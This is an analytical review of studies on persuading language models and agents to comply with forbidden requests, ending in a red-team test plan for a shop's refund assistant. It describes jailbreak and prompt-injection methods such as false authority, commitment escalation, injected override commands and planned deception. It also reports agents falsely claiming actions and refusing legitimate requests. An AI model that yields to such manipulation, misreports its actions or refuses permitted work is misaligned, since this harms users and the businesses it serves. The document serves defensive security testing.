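| Principle | Difference between the persuasive version and the control | Insult: control | Insult: persuasion | Drug: control | Drug: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer, not an unknown person, vouches for the request | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
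| Commitment | The model first grants a milder request | 18.8% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Liking | The user praises the model instead of humans | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | The user claims to have put more work into a favour | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | The model supposedly has a minute to help, not unlimited time | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | Most other models supposedly agreed, not just a few | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
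| Unity | The user says the model feels like family | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 pairs showed a clear increase. The exception was liking with the drug request, where the control was already at 99.9%, leaving almost no room for an increase.

GPT-4o mini answered the same question about lidocaine 0.7% of the time in one control and 99.9% of the time in another, although neither control was meant to persuade. Incidental wording can therefore affect compliance more than any of the principles. In the social proof control for the insult, the user said that only 8% of other models had agreed. GPT-4o mini complied 90.4% of the time, far more often than in any other insult control, even though a model that copied others should have become less willing.

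The large number of conversations also makes the result look more general than it is. Repeating one pair of texts a thousand times measures its effect precisely, but doesn't show whether another way of claiming authority would work as well. For conclusions about the principles, the sample is closer to 14 pairs than to 28,000 conversations. Meincke and colleagues say that their results apply to these wordings and don't show that one principle is stronger than another.

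They also tested three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 conversations. The average increase in compliance fell from 39 percentage points to 28. Commitment was again the most reliable principle, but the ranking of the others varied by request. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only half of the conversations, because compliance in the rest was already so high or so low that the principles made little difference.

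In the university's online summary, Meincke and colleagues write that authority made the model 65% more likely to comply. The increase was about 65 percentage points, not 65%. Averaged over the two requests, compliance was 18% with the control prompts and 84% with the authority prompts, more than four times as high.

### The follow-up on newer models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled. They dropped the insult request and asked how to make six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

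The increase appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle and was statistically significant in 19. Commitment had the largest effect (47% to 83%), followed by unity (23% to 45%) and social proof (57% to 76%). The other four principles each added 7 to 10 points. Without commitment, the average increase would be about 12 points instead of 16.

The follow-up is better evidence than the first study. It covers models from three developers, and it sorts replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, which suits newer models that often answer in part. In the published authority example, both versions mention the same famous scientist and the same stranger and differ only in which of them asks the question, so the presence of a famous name can't explain the difference in compliance between them. Authority raised compliance by only 10 points in this study, compared with 65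 in the first, though the two studies used different models and requests.

The team chose substances whose synthesis the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, because persuasion can't show an effect if a model always does one or the other. The 35.3% therefore doesn't estimate how often these models help with drug synthesis in general, and the increase might be much smaller for requests that a model almost always refuses.

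Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user doesn't need technical expertise, only well-known persuasion tactics. This makes their experiment relevant to simulating ordinary people. However, their messages are fixed in advance, whereas the programs in the next two studies adapt to the target's replies.

### Automated persuasion over several turns

*Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* (Liu and Lin, 2025) reports an average attack success rate of 88.1% for a program that psychologically manipulates language models over several turns. Liu and Lin tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, using a judge based on GPT-4. They compared it with four existing methods, including PAP, which uses the persuasive rewording of Zeng and colleagues.

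| Method | Average that the paper prints | Average of the paper's five results |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lin's program | 88.10% | 89.86% |
| PAP: persuasive rewording | 87.42% | 85.66% |
| CoA: deception over several turns | 72.90% | 72.90% |
| PAIR: repeated automated revision | 55.12% | 55.12% |
| AutoDAN: automated search for wording | 40.84% | 40.84% |

Two of the printed averages don't match the results they summarise, which changes the program's lead over simple persuasive rewording from 4.2 points to 0.7. The figure of 88.10% also appears elsewhere in the paper as the program's average against models with an added defence, where the arithmetic is correct, so it may have been copied here by mistake. The paper also gives two success rates for GPT-4o mini without a defence, 89.5% and 86.9%. The true average is probably a little under 90%, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

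Feng and colleagues tested PsychJail on four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They used 543 harmful requests from three public collections and allowed up to five messages per request. A classifier from HarmBench, one of those collections, scored the replies, and a score above 0.9 counted as harmful. PsychJail succeeded 87.29% of the time on average, ahead of ten rival methods.

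These targets have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024. Anyone can download them, but few companies would choose them today for an assistant that handles money. Feng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each target, an advantage an outsider would rarely have. When they tested each attacker on the other three models, its average success rate was between 57% and 85%, depending on which model it had been trained against. This second test is closer to what a shop would face if it didn't disclose which model its assistant uses, although a determined attacker might guess the model and practise on a copy.

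Success rates can be much lower on newer models. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested another multi-turn program that draws on research into social influence. It succeeded on all 80 harmful requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on 58.8% of them against GPT-5.1 and 42.5% against GPT-OSS 120B. The paper's figure of 2.46 queries per request understates the attack's difficulty because it excludes the attempts the program made while searching for a successful conversation.

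### How much of the success is due to psychology

If persuasion techniques explain PsychJail's success, it should clearly beat an otherwise equally strong attacker that doesn't use them. Its closest rival is TROJail, which also learns from whole conversations but doesn't specify any persuasion techniques.

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| ReNeLLM, the best single-turn method | 63.60% |
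| PsychJail, first message only | about 66% |
| X-Teaming, the third-best multi-turn method | 73.06% |
| TROJail | 86.23% |
| PsychJail, up to five messages | 87.29% |

PsychJail leads TROJail by 1.06 points when the three collections of requests count equally, although the smallest has 55 requests and the largest has 288. If every request counts equally, the lead shrinks to about 0.5 points, or roughly 10 more successes among 2,172 pairings of request and model. Either difference could easily be due to chance. TROJail also did better in four of the 12 combinations of model and collection.

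Most of PsychJail's advantage over single-turn methods appears to come from its later messages. Its first message succeeded about 66% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single-turn method, and later messages added another 21 percentage points. However, later messages give the attacker extra tries as well as a chance to adapt to the model's replies. To separate these effects, a tester could compare a five-message conversation with five separate opening messages that ignore earlier replies. Both would use the same number of messages, so any advantage would come from the conversation rather than from extra tries.

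Feng and colleagues argue that their attacker's gains come from its psychological design and not from generic training on long conversations. They base this on ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time. When they removed a requirement, based on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, that the attacker analyse how the target has interpreted the previous message, success against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 92.99% to 87.71%.

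The ablations show that PsychJail depends on this part, but they don't establish that attackers in general need psychology. TROJail, which has no such requirement, averaged about 92.3% on the same model, almost as much as the full PsychJail. Removing any part can also damage a system designed around it. The biggest drop, to 66.54%, came from removing the initial training on example conversations, which mainly taught the attacker the expected output format.

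None of PsychJail's four ablations removed its 40 persuasion techniques. A direct test would train the same attacker with the same number of turns, but replace the techniques with 40 labels unrelated to persuasion, such as different text formats. If the attacks succeeded about as often, PsychJail's strength would come from training and repeated messages. The test would need to cover several target models, because the four ablations all used Qwen2.5 7B.

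The techniques PsychJail learned also match Cialdini's principles only loosely. It relied mainly on storytelling and logical appeals against all four models, and never used 13 of the 40 techniques, including reciprocity and supply scarcity. The models might still have been vulnerable to those 13, since the attacker may have stopped experimenting once it found something else that worked. Two other language models checked a sample of its messages and agreed that 85.7% used the technique the attacker had named, so the labels are somewhat reliable.

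Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the techniques themselves by removing one group of influence factors at a time from attacks on GLM-4.7, an open model. With every group available, the attacks succeeded 75.0% of the time.

| Group removed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task clarity and perceived ability | 56.2% |
| Promise of a gain | 57.5% |
| Rapport | 71.2% |
| Pressure | 71.2% |
| Legitimacy and social norms | 77.5% |

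The most important group of techniques included appeals to the target's abilities, but also making the request concrete, which is hardly a form of persuasion. Promising a gain is a better example of psychological influence, and it mattered almost as much. Removing appeals to legitimacy raised the success rate, but only by two successes in 80 requests. The program could replace a missing technique with a similar one, so a small drop in success doesn't prove that a technique had no effect. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural, not causal.

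The results for PAP support persuasion more strongly. In Liu and Lin's comparison, persuasive rewording succeeded almost 13 percentage points more often than CoA, a multi-turn method. Feng and colleagues discuss PAP as the main earlier work on persuasion but did not test it. They did test a method named CoA, which succeeded only 5.8% of the time against their models, compared with 72.9% in Liu and Lin's paper. That gap shows how much these rates depend on the targets, the judge and how researchers implement other teams' methods, so it would be unwise to combine the two papers' results into one ranking.

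Persuasive language can therefore help an attacker, especially compared with weaker methods. But there is little evidence that naming persuasion techniques adds much for an attacker that already practises on its target and can send several messages. For the shop, testing over several rounds is therefore more important than testing all 40 techniques.

### Psychological weakness or patterns in text

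Researchers disagree about how to interpret these effects. Liu and Lin argue that models inherit psychological weaknesses from the people who wrote their training text, and that an attacker can manipulate a model's internal psychological state. They support this with questionnaires that measure traits such as self-doubt on a scale from 0 to 5. After their attack, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.45 for self-doubt, compared with 2.05 after PAP and 0.51 after AutoDAN.

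The questionnaires can't establish a model's internal state, because the model generates its answers as a continuation of the conversation. If someone keeps telling the model that it is wrong, it is likely to express doubt, whether or not anything resembling doubt affects its other behaviour.

Liu and Lin also told models to adopt different personalities before attacking them. Their program succeeded against GPT-4o mini 96.5% of the time when the model played a sycophant and 85.1% when it played a Machiavellian. They treat this as evidence that each personality has its own psychological weaknesses. But AutoDAN, which searches for effective wording without matching it to a personality, showed a similar drop, from 45.2% to 35.2%, so the model may simply be more compliant in general when it plays a sycophant.

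Meincke and colleagues use the word "parahuman" for models that behave as if they had human motives, without claiming that models have feelings. Their explanation starts with patterns in the training data, which contain many passages in which a person cites an expert and somebody then agrees. A model may learn from these that agreement tends to follow. In the 2026 study, they add that human raters reward polite and cooperative replies, which could strengthen these patterns.

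In both accounts, the behaviour comes from human text, so evidence of its origin would not settle the dispute. A more useful difference between them is how general the behaviour should be. If a model has a human-like weakness, many different techniques should work on it, under roughly the conditions in which they work on people. If it has learned separate patterns, it may respond strongly to one technique and not at all to another, and small changes in wording may greatly change its response.

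Meincke and colleagues report that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments, which favours separate patterns. The wide range of control rates also suggests that the model was sensitive to features of the text that have little to do with persuasion. But the consistent increases across three newer models suggest that the effects are not peculiar to one system.

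Jordan provides the most direct evidence against a general human-like weakness. Each of nine models received a request so extreme that it was likely to refuse, followed by a smaller version of the same request. The 60 smaller requests asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Two models from other developers judged the replies. The table compares the results with making the smaller request directly.

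| Model | Asked directly | After the larger request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
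| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. This table includes all three models from the follow-up by Meincke and colleagues, and door-in-the-face produced no clear increase in any of them. The researchers' seven principles therefore don't represent everything that works on people.

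A decrease may be consistent with human behaviour, since in experiments on people an excessive or illegitimate first request can make the second less likely to succeed. Jordan's first requests were excessive, as they demanded a complete ranking of institutions and an insult to anyone who disagreed. But the same requests raised compliance in Opus 5 and lowered it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the two models complied at similar rates when asked directly. Human psychology alone therefore can't predict which models will comply more and which will comply less.

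Jordan also tested two alternative explanations. Starting with a harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, so a longer conversation alone doesn't explain the gains in the Claude models. A refused request on an unrelated topic was less effective than a refused larger version of the same request, so the relation between the two requests mattered. Moving from the larger request to the smaller one resembles the concession that researchers believe is important in people. Jordan's own explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, and that the result depends on how much a refusal appeared to rule out.

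The effect didn't carry over when Jordan used requests from public safety benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. No model's compliance rate rose significantly, and that of Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. These requests often asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the original 60 asked only for an opinion. Door-in-the-face may therefore be a poor choice for an attacker who wants a model to do something, although none of these experiments gave the model a tool to act with.

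### Observations that would separate the explanations

A more precise test would check whether the conditions that change an effect in people also change it in models. Door-in-the-face works on people when the same person makes both requests without a delay, and a change of requester can reverse the effect. A tester could keep both requests fixed and vary only who makes the second. If compliance changed as it does in people across many wordings, that would support a human-like response to concessions. Compliance that depended mainly on particular phrases would favor the pattern explanation.

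*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) points out that human experiments predict the shape of a response as well as its direction. People may move towards an opinion that differs moderately from their own but reject one that differs too much. A test that records only whether a model gave in can't detect such a curve. To test social proof, a tester could tell the model that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of others had agreed, then compare its responses with those of people told the same thing. Matching one human curve would be weak evidence, since descriptions of famous psychology experiments are probably in the training data. Matching several curves in unfamiliar situations would be harder to attribute to training data.

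Meincke and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt; one wrote that "the user is trying to butter me up". If the Persuasion Knowledge Model applies to language models as it does to people, compliance should fall when a model identifies the tactic. To test this, the tester could add a neutral warning about the tactic to a random half of otherwise identical conversations, and a warning of similar length about something irrelevant to the other half. Comparing conversations in which the model did and didn't identify the tactic would not be enough, because the more obvious attempts may also be less persuasive.

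Training experiments could show most clearly whether manipulation techniques exploit a shared weakness or rely on separate patterns. Researchers could train a model to resist false claims of authority, then test it with flattery, appeals to unity and foot-in-the-door requests. They would also need to check that it still complied with ordinary requests. If this resistance carried over to the other techniques, that would suggest a shared weakness, which developers might be able to reduce with a few kinds of training. If only the response to authority changed, the techniques would probably rely on separate patterns, and developers would have to test and fix each one.

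## Framework-based and manipulation-based tests compared on one application

Most experiments on persuading models end when the model writes something it should have refused to write. The refund fraudster, however, needs the shop assistant to call the refund tool. Several research teams have tested persuasion on agents that can click, pay and cancel, which brings manipulation tests closer to those that OWASP and other frameworks recommend.

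### Persuasion in material that an agent reads

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang et al., 2025) tests agents on copies of six websites, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, with persuasive text inserted. While doing an ordinary task, such as summarising reviews, the agent comes across a passage urging it to press a button or follow a link. Each passage combines one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five technical methods, such as a false list of reasoning steps or a command to ignore earlier instructions. Applying these 35 combinations to each of 18 tasks gives 630 cases. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link.

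Across six models from 2025, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 43%. Every attack contained a persuasion principle, with no plain instruction for comparison, so the study can't establish Korgul and colleagues' claim that the weaknesses are psychologically driven.

The principles can at least be compared with each other, since each appeared in 540 attacks. Social proof succeeded 32% of the time and unity 18%. The technical methods succeeded between 15% and 31% of the time, with the command to ignore earlier instructions the least successful. The type of clickable element made a much bigger difference, which Cialdini's principles don't predict. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of the buttons but only 6% of the hyperlinks, and two other models showed similar gaps.

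Injected text can also work without much persuasion. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attack program, broke AgentDojo scenarios using injections with a median length of 31 words. Emotional appeals never succeeded for it, although they did for a rival program. However, *AutoPI* stopped at the first success in each scenario, so it may have stopped before trying them.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) has the kind of control that Korgul and colleagues lacked. It tests dark patterns, website designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend. With the patterns removed, leading agents completed more than 99% of the tasks and never made the unwanted choice, so the patterns caused the failures. The attacker in such a test is a website owner, so the shop assistant would face this attack only if it browsed other companies' sites.

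*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) directly compared persuasion with injected instructions. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, some agents buy meals or building work for customers and others represent the businesses. One business had an honest description in the control condition. In the other conditions, its description contained fake awards, fake popularity, frightening claims about competitors, or a basic or strong injected instruction. The team counted the payments the business received, which is what a dishonest business would care about.

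These manipulations barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Persuasion had little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable. Injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and popularity led the two smaller models to send it more payments.

On the weaker models, an injected instruction had a larger effect than persuasion. But the strong injection also used persuasion, including a made-up emergency and accusations that competitors had committed crimes, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two. No condition added a fake award to the basic instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether persuasion would have made that instruction more effective.

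Agents in the same market had a larger weakness, which businesses could exploit without manipulation. The agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by lying. A tester working from a list of security risks or persuasion techniques would not have thought to check for this.

### Customers who want something the rules forbid

The closest published match to the shop's problem is IBM's *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025). It simulates customers who want an airline's agent to break its own rules, for instance by cancelling a ticket that can't be cancelled. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action the customer wanted. Other mistakes by the agent don't count, because the attacker gains nothing from them.

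The researchers built the test from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They ran each request on an agent that had no rules and compared its actions with the correct ones. A person then checked whether any extra actions were violations. This produced 20 airline requests, each run four times. In the results below, GPT-4o plays both customer and agent.

| What the simulated customer did | Conversations in which the attack succeeded |
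|---|---|
| Used a general-purpose jailbreak | 35.0% |
| Simply asked | 42.5% |
| Kept repeating the request | 47.5% |
| Injected instructions into the chat | 47.5% |
| Made emotional appeals | 50.0% |
| Planned a deception around the airline's rules | 70.0% |

Simply asking worked in 34 of 80 conversations, and emotional appeals worked in 40. A difference of six conversations could easily be chance, so this is little evidence that emotional appeals work better. CRAFT, the planned deception, has a clearer lead. In CRAFT, one program picks out the rules that matter for the request, others decide which false claims would satisfy those rules and which true facts to leave out, and a last one holds the conversation.

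Removing only the program that planned the false claims cut the success rate to 46.6%, close to that of simply asking, and removing only the one that analysed the rules cut it to 55%. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing which facts the decision depended on and lying about them. The shop can catch many of these lies by using software to look up the facts. For example, an agent can check the booking for insurance instead of relying on the customer's answer.

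A second set of 30 requests, this time in a shop setting, supports the same conclusion. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o never skipped this step when simply asked to, and it did so in only 2.5% of conversations with CRAFT. Qwen2.5 70B skipped it in 31.7% of conversations with CRAFT, so a clear rule in the prompt is still weaker than software that refuses to act before the check.

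These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably give lower rates. CRAFT could also read the airline's complete policy, while the shop's fraudster sees only the published part. The method would still suit the shop, which could turn its ordinary customer-service tests into fraud tests in the same way.

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, also simulates customers who want undeserved concessions, using 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of service. Roughly 13% to 17% of attacks succeeded in a middle group that included shopping support, compared with about 56% for airline support. However, the tested models had no tools, and two language models scored only the first reply, so a reply that promised a refund would count as a successful attack even if the shop's software never paid it.

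### Persuasion with and without an added injection

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that manage a person's payments, messages, shopping and other affairs in more than 30 simulated applications. The attacker, played by GPT-5.4, can only send messages from outside. It might pose as a relative and ask for a small sum, then gradually ask for larger ones. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised transfer or gives away credentials.

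The benchmark has 320 tasks based on documented fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. Half are in Chinese and half in English. Each task ran twice, once with persuasion alone and once with injected commands added to the attacker's messages. The table gives some of the Chinese results. The losses are averages over all tasks, including those in which the agent lost nothing.

| Agent's model | Success: persuasion | Success: with injection | Average loss: persuasion | Average loss: with injection |
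|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | ¥53 | ¥496 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | ¥0 | ¥73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | ¥142 | ¥46 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | ¥1,413 | ¥529 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | ¥3,536 | ¥891 |

Without a safety prompt, adding injected commands raised the success rate for eight of the 11 models and lowered it for three, including Opus 4.6. He and colleagues suggest that Opus recognised the commands and became more suspicious of the whole conversation. They conclude that resistance to persuasion and resistance to injection are separate abilities. The best evidence for this is the row for GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt, an agent that would have seemed almost immune if tested only on persuasion.

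Losses often moved in the opposite direction to success rates. Injection made attacks on MiniMax-2.7 succeed more often but cut the average loss by more than 60%. According to He and colleagues, injected commands interrupt the slow build-up to larger sums, so the agent either pays a small amount quickly or refuses. An attacker trying to steal as much money as possible would therefore do better against that model without injection, even though fewer attacks would succeed.

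The design shows what injection adds to persuasion, but the team would also have had to test injected commands without a story around them to measure the reverse. Korgul and colleagues didn't run this comparison either, Bansal and colleagues ran it only partly, and the IBM results suggest that emotional appeals add a small gain at most. None of the four studies therefore establishes that persuasion makes a plain injected instruction more effective.

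He and colleagues also report that successful attacks rose sharply once the agent could no longer check a story with the person's family, which they take as proof that such checks are the main defence. But the attacker also received much more personal information at that point, which could explain much of the rise. The agents had rarely checked anything while they could, and even the most careful model verified fewer than a third of suspicious claims.

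Attack success rates were sometimes low because agents refused legitimate requests too. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of a separate set of legitimate requests, and 55% with the safety prompt. Agents also claimed to have taken actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. A judge that reads only the conversation, as Zhang's judges do, could count such a claim as a good defence, or count a false promise of payment as a loss.

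### The approaches compared by attacker profile

Framework-based tests usually cover many routes into an application, while manipulation-based tests examine one route, conversation, in depth. The studies of agents fall between the two.

| | Framework-based test | Manipulation test on a model | Persuasion test on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose goal | Anyone who could exploit a listed weakness; the tester has to choose | Usually somebody who wants forbidden text | A fraudster or dishonest business that wants money, data or a click |
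| Access | Chat, email, documents, suppliers, logs | Messages to the model | Chat, or text on a page the agent reads |
| Knowledge | Often the system's design, which the tester needs to find the routes | Earlier replies, and sometimes a score for each | From basic facts about the victim to the company's full rules |
| Resources | A tester's time, divided among many routes | Up to many thousands of automated conversations | A strong model and up to 30 turns with IBM's agent |
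| Constraints | Whatever the tester adds | Almost none | A believable story, but no closed accounts |
| What counts as success | A weakness the tester can demonstrate | A judge decides that the model complied | A forbidden action, a payment or a click |
| What a result costs | Staff time and access to the whole system | Little per conversation once the program exists | A working copy of the application, plus about an hour to design each SEA task |
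| Relation to recorded attacks | Incidents influence the list, as with a quarter of OWASP's ranking | Techniques come mostly from research on people | SEA uses records of fraud against people; the other tests mostly use invented cases |

In the last row, SEA comes closest to the record, but its records describe criminals who deceived people.

Having a model write SEA's tasks could reduce the work of producing them, but the model-written tasks were less effective in tests. Against Qwen3-8B, tasks designed by people succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set written by a model. From this, He and colleagues conclude that human design is essential. However, the models received only a domain and a difficulty level, while the people had fraud cases and specialists to consult. A model given the shop's refund records might do much better.

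### Two tests of the shop assistant

Suppose the shop hires one tester for each approach. The first tester starts from frameworks and lists everything the assistant reads and every tool it can use. Moia and colleagues offer a more detailed starting point than a list of ten risks because they sort threats by severity and by type of application, from simple chatbots to agents. The first tester reports that strangers can reach the model by email, that a contractor can read customers' addresses in a log, and that the refund tool checks each refund but not the total a customer has already received.

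All the figures for the shop from here on are invented. The second tester plays the refund fraudster in 50 conversations and gets the assistant to request an undeserved refund in 15 of them, a persuasion rate of 30%, but doesn't know how many of those refunds the shop would pay. The first tester can find out by sending refund requests straight to the surrounding software, as in the test with a script in place of the model. Suppose the software's checks let through 10% of the undeserved requests, and those refunds average £80.

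expected loss per fraudulent conversation = persuasion rate × pass rate × average refund paid = 0.30 × 0.10 × £80 = £2.40

| | Persuasion rate | Pass rate | Average refund paid | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 10% | £80 | £2.40 |
| Assistant that is harder to persuade | 15% | 10% | £80 | £1.20 |
| Stricter permission checks | 30% | 5% | £80 | £1.20 |
| Both | 15% | 5% | £80 | £0.60 |

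Halving the persuasion rate helps exactly as much as halving the pass rate, so the shop should start with whichever is easier. Tightening the checks will often be easier. A software rule gives the same result however the customer phrases the request, and it also limits what an outsider can do by injecting instructions by email. The gain from making the assistant harder to persuade may disappear when the fraudster finds a better story.

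The formula works only if the pass rate and the £80 figure describe the same kind of refund. The pass rate has to come from requests for refunds like those the fraudster obtains, because checks that stop a £500 refund may let a £20 one through. The £80 has to be the average refund paid, not the average requested. If the shop introduced a £50 ceiling on refunds, both the pass rate and the average would change.

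The shop can't get any of these figures from a jailbreak score. Suppose the maker of a new backbone model reports that its jailbreak rate has fallen from 8% to 2%. The shop still wouldn't know how often the model would accept a false story about a lamp, and it would learn nothing about the refund checks, which aren't part of the model. In the IBM test, the general-purpose jailbreak did no better than simply asking.

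Measuring the loss from complete conversations alone would take many of them. With 15 refund requests and a pass rate of 10%, there is about a 21% chance (0.9^15) that the software pays none. The shop would then see no loss and might conclude that it had no problem. Sending 500 similar requests directly to the software takes little effort and would usually give a measured pass rate between about 7% and 13%.

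The expected loss also helps the shop decide how much testing to buy. In the earlier example, the shop read 1,000 conversations without finding an attack but still could not rule out about 600 attempts a year. At £2.40 each, those attempts would cost £1,440. Designing 320 tasks at an hour each, as for SEA, would take one person eight working weeks and cost far more than £1,440. A few dozen test conversations are enough for the fraudster. A leaked address could cost the shop much more than an £80 refund, so testing against the outsider may deserve more of the budget.

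### What each approach can miss

A tester who works through a framework can try every route once and still miss a failure that develops slowly. A study by He and colleagues found that agents judged each payment separately, so an attacker who began with ¥50 could work up to more than ¥3,000. Nakash and colleagues saw agents reject a false claim, then accept it when the customer repeated it later in the conversation. A script that sends single refund requests would miss both failures. Some frameworks, such as *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), which was written for practitioners, are limited to attacks that consist of a single message.

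The framework's supporters could answer that the first tester noticed, without any conversation, that nothing limited a customer's total refunds. A cap per customer would stop the slow build-up even if the shop did not understand how it worked. But the shop would not learn from a cap that its assistant accepts a claim when a customer repeats it, and someone would still have to set the cap. A cap that is too high leaves small lies profitable, while one that is too low makes honest customers with two broken lamps wait for a human.

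Manipulation tests may measure failures that no attacker of this application wants. The fraudster has no use for the drug recipes in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues or the harmful text that PsychJail obtains. A shop could spend its budget making the model refuse such requests and still lose just as much in refunds. Even the agent studies can measure outcomes unrelated to the attacker's goal. Korgul and colleagues measure clicks that lead to a hostile website, which are a serious step in an attack on a browsing agent but irrelevant to an assistant that can't browse.

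The evidence so far is against relying on a model's resistance to manipulation to carry over from one task to another. SEA's ranking of models changed with both the language and the type of attack. GPT-5.4 failed in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, while Gemini 3.1 failed in 52.5% and 38.8%. Those who run manipulation tests can argue that the exact request matters less than the weakness behind it, because a model that gives in to false authority over a recipe may also give in over a refund, but that argument is good only if resistance carries over between tasks.

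Each approach therefore misses something that the other can find with fairly little effort. The shop needs a framework to find out where an attacker could get in and what the software would allow, and test conversations to find out how often its own customers could persuade the assistant to do something it should refuse.

### A combined test plan

The shop could combine the approaches in this order:

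1. Choose the attackers. The shop writes a profile for the fraudster, the outsider and the rival, and defines success for each as money paid, data received or a system prompt copied.
2. List the routes. A tester uses OWASP's lists and the system's design to find every place where one of these attackers could put text, and marks the routes that the test will leave out.
3. Test the software with a script in place of the model. This gives the pass rate, and the shop fixes the obvious gaps before paying for conversations.
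4. Run the conversations. A simulated fraudster, under the account limits proposed earlier, talks to the complete assistant about orders whose true condition the tester knows. The tester records how much money the shop pays out.
5. Test the inbox separately, with hostile emails that the simulated outsider can revise but whose effects the outsider can't see.
6. Send honest requests. Some customers really did receive broken lamps, and the shop needs to know how many of them each new defence turns away.

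The fourth step should show whether persuasion makes any difference. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) compares agents that received persuasive text, neutral text of the same length, or no extra text. The shop could adapt this design by having the fraudster make the same undeserved claim in four ways:

| | No injected command | Injected command |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | Plain request | Injection only |
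| Persuasive text | Persuasion only | Both |

The difference between the two cells on the right shows what persuasion adds to an injected instruction, which the published studies leave open. All four versions should be about equally long and contain the same facts. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, puts the 40 persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues in a single family, reasons to comply, but notes that their attack prompts also reworded the request and sometimes added a persona or a fictional setting. If the shop's persuasive version did the same, the comparison would measure the effects of those changes along with that of persuasion.

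Some of the fraudster's opening messages should come from the shop's log of refused refunds, but the fraudster also has to adapt. *AgentPhishing* (2026) found that email agents that did well on existing phishing messages could still miss, and obey, messages that a program had refined against them. The shop can rerun the third and sixth steps after every software change, but it needs to repeat the conversations mainly when it changes the backbone model, the instructions or the refund rules.

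### Questions to ask of a report

A shop that buys its tests from a vendor, or reads about somebody else's, can ask the following of any report that claims to simulate real attackers:

- Who is the attacker, and where did the profile come from? A profile drawn from the shop's own refund records is better evidence than a persona that a model invented. If the report names only a technique, it has no attacker.
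- Did the tester attack the bare model or the complete assistant?
- What had to happen for an attack to count? The report should say whether the assistant promised a refund, requested one or paid one, and who or what decided.
- How many tries did the attacker get, and does the rate count messages, conversations or scenarios?
- What did a plain request achieve? Without that figure, a success rate of 50% for emotional appeals sounds alarming. In the IBM test, simply asking achieved 42.5%.
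- What did the attacker know, and what did failure cost them?
- How much did the successful attacks take? Two assistants with the same success rate can lose very different sums.
- How many honest customers did the same version of the assistant refuse?
- Which routes and attackers did the tester leave out? A report on the fraudster's conversations has no bearing on the stranger's email, however low its success rate.
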